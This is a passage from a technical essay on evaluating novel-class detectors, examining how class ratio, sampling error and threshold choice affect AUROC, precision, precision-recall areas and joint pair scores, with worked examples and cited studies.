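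That type is the one in which the attributes cause the class. Webb and Ting's example is a golfer who plays exactly when the weather is pleasant and there are no other commitments. Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose that a classifier knows only the weather and predicts golf on every pleasant day, and that the weather and the commitments are independent. The classifier never misses a game, but it raises a false alarm on every pleasant day when the golfer is busy. With days of golf as the positive class, the results are:

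| | Pleasant days | Free days | Days with golf | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 50% | 25% | 1/3 | 0.83 |
| Better weather | 80% | 50% | 40% | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Fewer commitments | 50% | 80% | 40% | 1/6 | 0.92 |

The golfer plays on 40% of days in both of the last two rows, but the AUROC falls in one and rises in the other. With better weather, more of the days without golf are pleasant, and these are the days the classifier mistakes for golf days. Predicting the new AUROC requires knowing why the frequency of golf changed as well as the new frequency.

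Fawcett and Flach agree that the two rates are unlikely to stay constant in such cases, but in many other problems the class causes the attributes. One of their examples is an infection that causes fever, coughing and weakness. An epidemic increases the number of infected patients, but unless the organism mutates, an infected patient should have the same symptoms as before. Another is a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with heated vapour. As the heating elements age, they fail more often and produce more defective tubes, but the defect looks the same in the tests. In both cases the class ratio changes as if someone had drawn more samples from one class, so the ROC curve stays the same.

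Their last example, mobile phone fraud, is more complicated. The class (fraudulent or legitimate) also causes the behaviour that the classifier takes as input. But legitimate users include businesses, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies, and there may be several types of fraudster. If fraud increases because one type becomes more active, the typical behaviour of fraudsters changes too. Fawcett and Flach concede that this is a problem for ROC curves even when the class causes the attributes.

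For most detectors of new classes, as in the infection and tubes examples, the class causes the input's features. For example, a photograph looks the way it does because it shows a wind farm. The golfer's problem should therefore be rare with these detectors.

The concession about phone fraud, however, applies fully to these detectors. The new group consists of every class outside the training set, so it is very mixed, and it seldom grows evenly. A food classifier may receive many more images from new classes because a restaurant chain has launched a dish, or because users have started to upload selfies. The class ratio could be the same in both cases, but selfies may be much easier for the detector to flag than an unfamiliar dish. The base group can also change, for instance when some of the trained dishes go out of season.

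Fawcett and Flach end by asking anyone who attacks a common assumption to say how often it fails, what happens when it does, and what people should do instead. For detectors of new classes, the assumption probably fails often, because when the number of new inputs changes, their kind usually changes too. The weighted average shows that the effect can be as large as the differences between subclasses.

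It is better to report a separate AUROC for each kind of new input. Readers who expect a particular mix can then compute their own weighted average, and those who don't know what to expect can look at the lowest AUROC. Switching to overall accuracy would not help, because it depends on the class ratio and its two success rates also depend on the mix of subclasses.

### When the scores themselves change

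The argument also takes for granted that the detector gives a sample the same score whatever the class ratio is. This fails if somebody trains the detector again on data with a different ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is a base sample are

odds = (likelihood among base samples / likelihood among new samples) × (number of base samples / number of new samples)

Doubling the number of new samples in the training data halves these odds for every input. The order of the inputs stays the same, so a detector that learned the odds perfectly would keep its AUROC. But real detectors learn from limited data, and one trained on only a few new samples will have a poor estimate of what they look like. Its ranking and AUROC can therefore change with the training ratio.

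Fawcett and Flach recommend ROC curves for this situation as well. If researchers do not know what ratio to expect, they can train several classifiers on different proportions and draw a curve for each. Each curve holds for one trained classifier across different test ratios, but the same training method may produce a different curve if the training ratio changes.

In open-world prompt tuning, Hua and colleagues treat some base classes as new during training. Their split of the base classes therefore sets the training ratio, which does not depend on how many new images arrive later.

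The class ratio can greatly affect the AUROC of detectors that compare each input with the rest of the test data. Consider a crude detector that counts how many other images in the batch are similar to each image, and treats a low count as a sign that the image is new. Suppose all base images resemble one another, all new images resemble one another, and the two groups look different. In a batch of 90 base and 10 new images, each base image has a count of 89 and each new image has a count of 9, so the AUROC is 1. In a batch of 10 base and 90 new images, the counts are swapped and the AUROC is 0. With 50 of each, every image has a count of 49 and the AUROC is 0.5.

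Real detectors are less crude, but any method that normalises scores within a batch, or keeps adjusting the model as test samples arrive, could have a milder form of this problem. A result at one class ratio then can't be used to predict the result at another, and the only remedy is to test the detector at several ratios.

Hua and colleagues avoid the problem because their detector scores each image separately, by comparing it with the names of all the classes. The score therefore depends on the list of names but not on the other images. If a user adds another new class to the list, its name takes some probability away from the other names, and the amount varies from image to image. This can change the ranking even if the test images stay the same. Two test sets with the same class ratio can still have different lists of names, because the ratio is calculated only from the number of samples.

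### The true value and its estimate

Even when all the conditions hold, the AUROCs in the table for TCP are not exactly constant. The argument applies to the true AUROC, which would take unlimited samples to measure, and a test set gives only an estimate. Every random pair has the same chance of being in order, so the estimate is correct on average at any class ratio, but the ratio affects how far a single estimate is likely to be from the true value.

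Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of this deviation. With A for the AUROC, B for the number of base samples and N for the number of new ones, it is

SE = √[ (A(1 − A) + (N − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (B − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) / (B × N) ]

Q₁ is the probability that two random new samples both score below the same random base sample. Q₂ is the probability that one random new sample scores below two random base samples. The formula includes them because pairs that share a sample are not independent. For example, a single new image with an unusually high score puts many pairs in the wrong order.

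Both probabilities depend on the shape of the score distributions. Hanley and McNeil compared several shapes and found that the standard error hardly changed from one to another. They therefore suggest using the values for exponential distributions, which are easy to compute and slightly cautious for AUROCs of 0.8 or more:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.9, the formula gives these standard errors:

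| New samples | Base samples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 99,990 | 0.065 |

The first three test sets all have 1,000 samples, but the standard error is more than six times as large with 10 new samples as with 500. Adding 99,000 base samples to the third set makes practically no difference. Almost all the uncertainty comes from which ten new samples happened to be in the set, so a large test set with few new samples still gives an imprecise estimate.

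The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, would run from 0.77 to 1.03 for the third set. The upper limit is wrong because AUROC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil explain that estimates near 1 are skewed towards 0.5 and recommend an asymmetric interval for them.

The formula also treats the two groups differently, although AUROC itself does not. With 990 new samples and 10 base samples, it gives 0.029 instead of 0.065. This is because the formula uses an exponential model, in which the scores of new samples are more spread out than those of base samples, so a few new samples represent their group less reliably than a few base samples do. For a detector whose base scores are more spread out, having too few base samples would be worse.

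This explains the small changes in TCP's results. Hua and colleagues report a texture test set of 1,880 images, about half of them new. The smaller group therefore has fewer than a hundred images in the top and bottom rows of the table. For an AUROC of 0.78, the formula gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points when base images are scarce, 3 when new images are scarce, and 1 with the full test set. Because the rows share many of their images, their results should differ somewhat less than these figures suggest. The largest difference from the full-set result is 1.95 points, at a ratio of 10, which chance alone can explain.

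Chance matters more when researchers compare methods. On the full texture set, TCP has an AUROC of 78.47% and the method that Hua and colleagues propose has 78.58%. Repeating the tuning with a different random seed changes TCP's results by about half a point. The 0.11-point lead is too small to be meaningful even on a balanced test set, and an imbalanced one would make a real difference even harder to detect.

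Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 samples from each group for each detector. They assume that the two detectors are tested on separate sets of samples. If both score the same images, as is usual in machine learning, a paired comparison is more powerful, because an image that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other.

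Hermary and colleagues simulated random predictions at class ratios from 99:1 to 1:99, with 100 runs for each ratio. The average AUROC stayed at about 0.5 throughout, as the invariance argument requires. But at the most lopsided ratios, the runs that scored above 0.5 averaged about 0.75, so a detector that guesses could easily reach that score by chance in a single run. Two threshold-dependent measures, the F₁ score and the Matthews correlation coefficient, typically varied by less than 0.05.

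We would expect the figure of 0.25 if each run had about 100 samples. At 99:1, one group would then contain a single sample. If the scores are random, that sample is equally likely to have any rank, so the AUROC is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The values above 0.5 then average 0.75, which is 0.25 above 0.5.

With more samples the effect shrinks, even if the ratio stays the same. For random scores, the formula reduces to

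SE = √[ (B + N + 1) / (12 × B × N) ]

At a ratio of 99:1, the standard error is about 0.29 with 100 samples, 0.09 with 1,000 and 0.03 with 10,000. A lopsided ratio makes AUROC unreliable only because it leaves one group small. The time-series archive with 0.19% anomalies has 14 million measurements, of which nearly 27,000 are anomalous, so the formula gives a standard error below 0.002.

That last figure is too low, because the formula assumes independent samples. The archive has 250 series with one anomalous stretch each, and neighbouring measurements within a stretch tend to have similar scores, so the effective number of anomalies is probably closer to 250 than to 27,000. With 250, the standard error would be about 0.02. The same problem arises with the pixels of a defect or the frames of a video, where a test set can contain millions of new samples from only a few hundred separate events.

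## What an unchanged AUROC does not tell a user about rare inputs

When new inputs become rarer, a smaller share of a detector's flags are correct, even if its AUROC stays the same. Anyone who acts on a flag, for instance by sending the image to an expert, needs to know that share.

### Precision and the share of new inputs

If p is the share of new samples among all inputs, then a fraction p × TPR of the inputs is new and flagged, and a fraction (1 − p) × FPR is base and flagged. This gives the precision (the share of flagged samples that really are new):

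precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Take a detector that catches 95% of new samples and raises a false alarm on 5% of base samples. In 100,000 inputs, it produces these flags:

| Share of new inputs | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

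The TPR and FPR are the same in every row. As new inputs become rarer, there are fewer correct flags, while the number of false alarms levels off near 5,000. This happens even though the detector is very good, with an AUROC of 0.99 if its scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

correct flags / false alarms = (TPR / FPR) × class ratio

Here TPR / FPR is 19, so a flag multiplies the odds that an input is new by 19. When one input in a thousand is new, a flag raises the probability from 0.1% to 1.9%. That can be useful if a second check takes little effort, but a system that rejects every flagged image would turn away about 53 base images for every new one. To reach a precision of 50% when one input in a hundred is new, the TPR must be 99 times the FPR, so a detector with a TPR of 95% needs an FPR below 1%.

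The RARE25 competition shows the effect with real images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies, but few of the images show neoplasia (precancerous or early cancerous growth). *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition, in which eleven teams built neoplasia detectors. The teams trained on images with and without neoplasia, so it was not an unknown class, but the arithmetic is the same if the neoplasia images stand in for new samples.

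The test set had 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it, so about one image in eight showed neoplasia. The organisers expected a ratio closer to 1 to 100 in practice, so they also drew 1,000 random test sets at that ratio, each with all the images without neoplasia and a small sample of those with it. They ranked the teams by precision at the threshold where the TPR is 90%.

The winning team had an AUROC of 0.920. Its precision was 32% on the full test set but a median of only 3.5% at the realistic ratio of one neoplasia image for every 100 others, where no team reached 4%. By the formula, the change in ratio accounts for nearly all of this drop. The full-set precision implies an FPR of about 27%, and the same TPR and FPR give a precision of 3.3% at the realistic ratio. At 3.5%, a doctor would see about 28 false alarms for each correct flag. Jaspers and colleagues consider it essential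 to report precision, with its uncertainty, at the TPR that doctors require.

The ratio can also differ between groups of people who use the same model. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) uses blood tests to predict complications in patients with multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer) or ovarian cancer. For metastatic disease, the AUROC was 0.61 in the myeloma patients and 0.64 in the ovarian cancer patients. One diagnosis in this category, secondary tumours of the respiratory and digestive organs, had a prevalence of 1% in the myeloma patients and 28% in the ovarian cancer patients. Its average precision, which is the mean of the precisions at the score of each positive case, was 0.02 and 0.40 respectively. The two AUROCs are nearly equal, but a prediction of such tumours is much more likely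 to be right for an ovarian cancer patient.

The AUROC was 0.73 for both groups together, higher than for either alone. Lübberstedt and colleagues suggest that the model also used the difference in prevalence. If it identifies the type of cancer, it can correctly rank an ovarian patient with metastases above a myeloma patient without them, even if it uses little other information. So although the overall class ratio does not affect AUROC, a difference in prevalence between subgroups can raise it.

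### The best threshold moves

The table above kept the threshold fixed, but a user who knows that new inputs are rare can choose a stricter one. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives the condition for the threshold with the lowest total cost. With g(t) and f(t) for the densities of new and base samples at the score t, it is

cost of a miss × p × g(t) = cost of a false alarm × (1 − p) × f(t)

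Raising the threshold slightly flags a few more inputs. This is worthwhile as long as the new inputs among them, weighted by the harm of missing one, outweigh the base inputs, weighted by the harm of a false alarm. When p, the share of new inputs, falls, fewer of the added inputs are new, so the best threshold moves down to scores where new inputs are relatively more common.

We can calculate the effect for a detector with an AUROC of 0.95, whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best thresholds give these results:

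| Share of new inputs | TPR | FPR | Precision | Errors per 10,000 inputs | Errors if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 88% | 12% | 88% | 1,224 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 1.8% | 79% | 571 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 21% | 0.08% | 71% | 88 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5% | 0.002% | 66% | 9.8 | 10 |

When one input in a hundred is new, the best threshold lets 79% of the new inputs through, and the detector makes only 12 fewer errors per 10,000 inputs than having no detector. A user who keeps the threshold that was best when half the inputs were new will still catch 88% of the new inputs, but will get about 1,200 false alarms per 10,000 inputs and a precision of 7%.

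That may still be the right choice, because a miss often does far more harm than a false alarm. In Hand's condition, the cost of a miss multiplies p. If that cost is 99 times the cost of a false alarm, the best threshold at a rate of one in a hundred is the same as with equal costs and equal numbers of both classes. A precision of 7% then results from a sensible decision, so low precision alone does not prove that a detector is bad or badly set up.

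The condition also shows which part of the ROC curve matters. The slope of the curve at a threshold is g(t) / f(t). If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is where the slope equals (1 − p) / p, which is 1 when new and familiar inputs are equally common and 99 when one input in a hundred is new. A curve usually reaches a slope of 99 only at its far left. Under the same assumption, a user who rarely sees new inputs therefore depends on a narrow strip of the curve, while AUROC covers its whole width.

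### The case for precision-recall curves

Many researchers have concluded that AUROC is misleading when one group is rare and that a precision-recall curve is better. This curve plots precision against TPR, also called recall, and the area under it is usually computed as the average precision. For a detector with random scores, this area is about p, the fraction of inputs that are positive, whereas AUROC is about 0.5 regardless of p.

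Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for this view in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a detector on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative samples, then on 1,000 positive and 10,000 negative samples. At one point on the ROC curve, the detector finds 500 positives in both tests but raises 160 false alarms in the first and 1,600 in the second, so its precision drops from about 75% to about 25%. The ROC curve is the same in both tests, and Saito and Rehmsmeier object that it doesn't show this difference.

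They also simulated two detectors that have the same AUROC but make their mistakes in different places. The names Early and Late will do for them here. The samples that Early finds most suspicious are nearly all new, but it scatters the other new samples among the base ones. Late mixes many base samples in with the new ones at the suspicious end, but almost none of the samples it considers safe are new. From the score distributions that Saito and Rehmsmeier chose, we can derive the two ROC curves:

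Early: TPR = FPR^(1/4)

Late: TPR = 1 − (1 − FPR)^4

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 32% | 4% |
| Precision at that FPR if 1 input in 100 is new | 24% | 4% |
| TPR at an FPR of 50% | 84% | 94% |

Early is much better for anyone who can follow up only a few flags. Its precision-recall area is larger at both ratios that Saito and Rehmsmeier tested, while the AUROCs are equal.

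The two measures can also rank programs differently on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier compared programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. One of their test sets, from a worm genome, had 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher precision-recall area, 0.106.

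### Two replies

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, repeated the simulation with Early and Late and got similar results, but they interpret them differently. To calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve, one needs only the class ratio, which is a property of the dataset. In one of their examples, with nine negatives for each positive, a point on the curve gives a precision of 87%, and with 99 negatives for each positive, the same point gives 39%. In their view, the ROC curve describes the detector itself, while the precision-recall curve describes the detector on one particular dataset.

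This makes precision-recall areas hard to compare between datasets. Richardson and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the class ratio by subtracting the area that random guessing would give, dividing by that area, and rescaling. None of these corrections worked, because the effect of the ratio depends on the shape of each detector's curve.

Their experiments also reveal a weakness of AUROC. They added negative samples to the test data for a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Randomly chosen negatives changed the precision-recall area but not the AUROC. Copies of the easiest negative raised the AUROC without changing the precision-recall area.

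The six-sample example from the earlier sections shows why. Adding 96 base samples with a score of 0.99 creates 192 more pairs, all in the right order, so the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.99. The average precision remains 0.75 because the detector flags both new samples before any of the added base samples. Richardson and colleagues correctly attribute the higher AUROC to easier data, not to the ratio. But a reader who sees only the AUROC of 0.99 cannot tell that most of the base samples were trivial.

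McDermott and colleagues compared how much AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve rise after correcting one ranking mistake. They define a mistake as a base sample that ranks as slightly more suspicious than the new sample next to it, and correcting it means swapping the two. They prove that AUROC rises by the same amount whichever mistake one corrects, while the precision-recall area rises more for a mistake nearer the suspicious end. The formula for this area divides each FPR by the share of all inputs that the detector flags at that threshold, so errors among the first few flags carry more weight.

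Six samples are enough for an example. The first order below has two mistakes, and each of the other rows corrects one of them:

| Order, most suspicious first | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| base, new, base, new, base, base | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| new, base, base, new, base, base | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| base, new, new, base, base, base | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The second row is better for a user who has time to check only one image, because that image is new. If the user has time for three, the third row is better, because those three images include both new samples, compared with one in the second row. Average precision is higher for the second row in either case, and AUROC is the same for both rows.

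McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve should depend on the intended use, not on class imbalance. They recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind and for uses where misses are especially harmful. They recommend the precision-recall area where false alarms are expensive, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for costly experiments.

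McDermott and colleagues also warn that the precision-recall area can favour some groups of people over others. If positives are much more common in one group, then under certain assumptions the correction to the ranking that raises the area most will be within that group. In a simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. Repeatedly making whichever change most improved AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. Selecting changes by precision-recall area improved it mainly in the group with more positives, and in one version made it worse in the other. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the two groups had similar shares of positives.

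The RARE25 results qualify the claim that class imbalance is not the key factor. The winning team had the largest precision-recall area on the full test set (0.822), but a team from the University of Tokyo had the largest median area at a ratio of 1 to 100 (0.532). Changing the class ratio can therefore change how detectors rank by precision-recall area, even though each detector's score for each image stays the same.

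Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations show that the ROC curve does not change with the class ratio, and both replies accept that precision does. The disagreement is about what the measure is for, not the mathematics. AUROC is the wrong measure for predicting how often a flag will be right at any ratio, and rare inputs only make the error more obvious. But a measure that changes with the ratio is a poor choice for comparing detectors across datasets or before anyone knows the ratio.

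Much of the literature does not make this distinction. McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that call the area under the precision-recall curve better than AUROC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation was a 2006 paper in which Davis and Goadrich argue that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative but do not recommend the area under it.

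### Hand's objection to averaging over thresholds

Hand's criticism of AUROC applies at any class ratio. It concerns the common idea that AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all the thresholds someone might choose.

1. How much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on the problem. It does not depend on the detector.
2. For a given detector, each cost ratio has a best threshold.
3. If nobody knows the cost ratio, one can assign probabilities to the possible ratios and average the lowest achievable loss over them.
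4. AUROC is equivalent to such an average if the thresholds have the same distribution as the detector's own scores.
5. Translating these thresholds back into cost ratios gives a different set of probabilities for each detector.

Comparing two detectors by AUROC is therefore like judging each one under a different assumption about how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm. Hand likens this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on each person's height.

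When scores are bell-shaped and the groups are equal in size, about 70% of the implied probability falls on cost ratios between 1:3 and 3:1 for a detector with an AUROC of 0.75. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.95, only 19% falls in that range. The share is smaller because a threshold is optimal when the cost ratio equals the odds that an input scoring exactly at the threshold is base, and a sharper detector produces more scores with extreme odds.

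Hand's remedy is the H measure, which uses one fixed distribution of costs for every classifier. He recommends that researchers who know something about the costs choose their own distribution and report the standard version as well.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from assuming that users always find the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, since the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. They instead treat all cost proportions as equally likely, independently of the detector, and set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen sample. For groups of equal size, the expected loss is then

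expected loss = (1 − AUROC) / 2 + 1/4

The same rule sets a random threshold for every detector, and a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. But even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 1/4, because many of the random thresholds are bad. The reply shows that AUROC can be interpreted consistently as average performance, although few users would set a threshold at random.

Setting the threshold to the score of a random sample means choosing at random what share of inputs to flag. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, accept that AUROC is consistent when a user must flag a fixed share of inputs, for example because a clinic can follow up only so many patients. But AUROC then treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate. That assumption is especially unrealistic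 for rare inputs, because even if only 1% of inputs are new, half of the weight goes to thresholds that flag more than half of all inputs.

Flach and colleagues point out that Hand's objection does not affect the reading of AUROC as a probability about pairs, because this reading involves no thresholds or costs. The objection does count against using AUROC to forecast average performance in use. Their reply shows that such a forecast can be consistent, but does not show that it is realistic. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later recommended the more practical procedure of choosing the threshold-setting method that fits what one knows about the conditions of use and comparing the models' expected losses under it.

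### Measuring part of the curve

If only part of the ROC curve matters, researchers can measure that part. The partial AUROC is the area up to a chosen FPR, often 0.1. Another common measure in out-of-distribution detection is the FPR at the threshold where the TPR is 95%. For Early and Late, these measures give very different results from AUROC:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
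| Average TPR for FPRs up to 10% | 45% | 18% |
| FPR at a TPR of 95% | 81% | 53% |
| Share of new samples missed at an FPR of 5% | 53% | 81% |

The second row is the partial AUROC divided by its width. By this measure, Early is the better detector for users who can tolerate few false alarms. Like the full AUROC, the measure does not change with the class ratio, and Richardson and colleagues recommend it for this reason. Two of the antibody programs they compared had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.87, but on the partial AUROC, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5, the better one scored 0.07 higher.

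Choosing the limit is still a problem. An FPR of 0.1 is strict if half the inputs are new, but if only one in a hundred is, even a detector that catches every new input has a precision of only 9% at that FPR. A limit of 0.01 would suit the second case better, but a test set with 1,000 base samples has only ten in that range, which makes the estimate less certain.

The last two rows show that "FPR at 95% TPR", unlike AUROC, depends on which group is called positive. If the new samples are positive, it is the share of base samples that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the new ones. If the base samples are positive, it is the share of new samples that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of the base ones. Late is better under the first definition and Early under the second.

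With either definition, the measure describes a decision that a user might make, and anyone who knows the class ratio can convert it into precision. But it covers only one point on the curve, and researchers use the test set's labels to find that point. A user has to set the threshold on earlier data and may get a quite different TPR. AUROC does not reveal this problem either. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2024), from the CMIH research group at Cambridge, warns that test set AUROC alone can hide a shift between the validation and test data.

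### When it helps to ignore the ratio

If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, the first detector is at least as good for every class ratio and every weighting of the two kinds of error. It also has the higher AUROC, so in this case a researcher who does not know the ratio can safely choose by AUROC. Average precision ranks the two detectors in the same order, but its value also depends on how many new samples the test set contains.

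Such clear cases may be uncommon. Hand cites a 1998 comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, in which a single classifier was best across the whole curve on only one of them. When curves cross, the better detector can depend on the class ratio. Early and Late both classify at most 74% of inputs correctly if half of them are new. If one in a hundred is new and both kinds of error count equally, Early at its best threshold catches 14% of the new inputs with very few false alarms. Late does best by never flagging anything, because its curve has a slope of at most 4 and flagging would help only if the slope exceeded 99.

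Because AUROC does not depend on the class ratio, it is useful for comparing detectors when researchers do not know the conditions of use, although a higher AUROC does not guarantee a better detector for each user. But a user cannot predict a detector's errors from its AUROC, even if they know the ratio. Early and Late have the same AUROC, but at an FPR of 1% and with one new input in a hundred, their precision is 24% and 4%. To predict precision, a user needs the TPR and FPR at the intended threshold as well as the ratio. If a paper includes the ROC curve with enough detail at low FPRs, users with different ratios can calculate their own precision.

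## Why AUROC says nothing about the classifier, and whether that matters

AUROC depends only on the detector scores and on whether each sample is base or new, so the classifiers g and h do not affect it. Replacing both with programs that pick class names at random would leave the order of every base-new pair, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. In a system with 500 base classes, base accuracy would fall to 0.2%.

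A bad classifier need not lower the AUROC, even when the detector takes its score from the classifier itself, as many detectors do. Suppose the score is the largest softmax probability, and a programming error moves every class name one place down the list, so that the output for "cathedral" is now labeled "arrival gate". The classifier now mislabels every image it used to label correctly, but the largest probability for each image is unchanged, so the AUROC is also unchanged.

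*OpenAUC* objects that "the close-set performance is ignored" (the close set is the base classes), and Hua and colleagues object that AUROC "ignores the classification performance in the second stage". Both objections are true by definition. How much this matters in practice is less clear, because researchers can also report accuracy, and good classifiers may tend to be good detectors.

### Reporting accuracy next to AUROC

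The simplest reply to the criticism is to report two or three numbers instead of one. *OpenAUC* objects that if one system has the higher AUROC and another the higher accuracy, the two numbers do not show which system is better overall. It also objects that accuracy counts images the classifier never receives, like the misdirected cathedral. Adding or multiplying the numbers does not help either. The paper proves that for any system with accuracy and AUROC below 1, there is a worse system with the same sum, and another worse system with the same product.

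Hua and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that must name both groups, and their proof needs only four images. Two of these are base samples, b1 and b2, and two are new samples, n1 and n2. Both systems have the same classifiers, which name b1 and n2 correctly and get b2 and n1 wrong. Only the detectors differ:

| Detector score | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | b1 (right name) | b2 (wrong name) |
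| Second | n1 (wrong name) | n2 (right name) |
| Third | b2 (wrong name) | b1 (right name) |
| Lowest | n2 (right name) | n1 (wrong name) |

Both systems have base and new accuracies of 0.5. Both also rank three of the four base-new pairs correctly, so each has an AUROC of 0.75. System 1's only mistake is ranking n1 above b2, which does little harm because the classifiers would misname both images anyway. System 2's only mistake is ranking n2 above b1, the only two images its classifiers can name correctly.

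Hua and colleagues compare the systems at the threshold in the middle, where two images count as new. System 1 then labels two of the four images correctly and System 2 labels none. We can extend the comparison to every threshold:

| Images flagged as new | Correct labels, System 1 | Correct labels, System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| The lowest | 2 | 1 |
| The two lowest | 2 | 0 |
| The three lowest | 2 | 1 |
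| All four | 1 | 1 |

System 1 is better than System 2 at every threshold that splits the images into two groups. System 2 never does better than it would if it had no detector and sent every image to the same classifier. The two systems have the same AUROC, base accuracy and new accuracy, so no formula that uses only these three numbers can distinguish them.

### How much the separate numbers determine

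The four images prove that systems can differ in ways that the separate numbers don't reflect, but not how large the difference can be for a system with realistic results. To find out, we can use the joint pair score, a convenient measure of success in both stages. For a system that must name both groups, it is the share of base-new pairs that the detector ranks correctly and in which the classifiers name both images correctly. It is 0.25 for System 1, because b1 outscores n2, and 0 for System 2.

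Let A be the AUROC, and let C be the share of pairs in which both images get the right name. Every base sample forms a pair with every new sample, so C is simply base accuracy × new accuracy. If there are no ties, the limits follow in two steps:

1. A pair that counts towards the joint score is in the right order and has two correct names. The joint score therefore cannot exceed A or C.
2. A share 1 − A of the pairs is in the wrong order. Even if all of these had two correct names, a share C − (1 − A) would still count.

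This gives

max(0, C + A − 1) ≤ joint pair score ≤ min(A, C)

Both limits can be reached, apart from rounding in small test sets. The joint score is highest when the detector makes its mistakes on images that the classifiers misname, and lowest when it makes as many mistakes as possible on images that the classifiers name correctly. In the four-image example, C is 0.25 and A is 0.75, so the joint score must lie between 0 and 0.25. System 1 scores 0.25 and System 2 scores 0.

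The width of the range is the smallest of A, 1 − A, C and 1 − C, so it never exceeds 1 − A. With an AUROC of 0.97, accuracy and AUROC together fix the joint score to within 3 percentage points, while with an AUROC of 0.75 the range can be as wide as 25 points. The range is also narrow for classifiers that are almost always right or almost always wrong.

The table uses results from Hua and colleagues as a check. It compares three existing methods with their own, GMoP (Gated Mixture-of-Prompts), on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects, and on the flower photographs. It also includes TCP on the textures as an example with a lower AUROC. All figures are percentages. The range comes from the formula above, and the column before the reported score is the product of AUROC and the two accuracies.

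| Dataset and method | Base accuracy | New accuracy | AUROC | Possible range | Product | Reported joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, GMoP | 76.13 | 70.46 | 96.94 | 50.6 to 53.6 | 52.0 | 52.64 |
| ImageNet, DeCoOp | 75.55 | 70.90 | 96.22 | 49.8 to 53.6 | 51.5 | 51.98 |
| ImageNet, DePT-Kg | 76.75 | 69.85 | 93.38 | 47.0 to 53.6 | 50.1 | 51.35 |
| ImageNet, Gallop | 79.25 | 64.02 | 95.93 | 46.7 to 50.7 | 48.7 | 49.01 |
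| Flowers, GMoP | 96.53 | 77.16 | 96.95 | 71.4 to 74.5 | 72.2 | 72.79 |
| Flowers, DeCoOp | 93.90 | 76.24 | 96.84 | 68.4 to 71.6 | 69.3 | 70.28 |
| Flowers, DePT-Kg | 97.68 | 75.38 | 92.83 | 66.5 to 73.6 | 68.4 | 69.46 |
| Flowers, Gallop | 98.60 | 70.94 | 94.50 | 64.4 to 69.9 | 66.1 | 65.69 |
| Textures, TCP | 81.85 | 55.80 | 78.47 | 24.1 to 45.7 | 35.8 | 37.92 |

Every reported score lies within its range. The range for GMoP on ImageNet is only 3 points wide, so a joint measure adds little to the three separate numbers. The range for TCP on the textures is more than 21 points wide, so the separate numbers give only a rough idea of the result.

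Sometimes the ranges are enough to compare two methods. On the flowers, the lowest possible score for GMoP is above the highest possible score for Gallop, so GMoP must have the higher joint score. The ranges for GMoP and DePT-Kg overlap, so we can't tell from the three numbers alone which is better.

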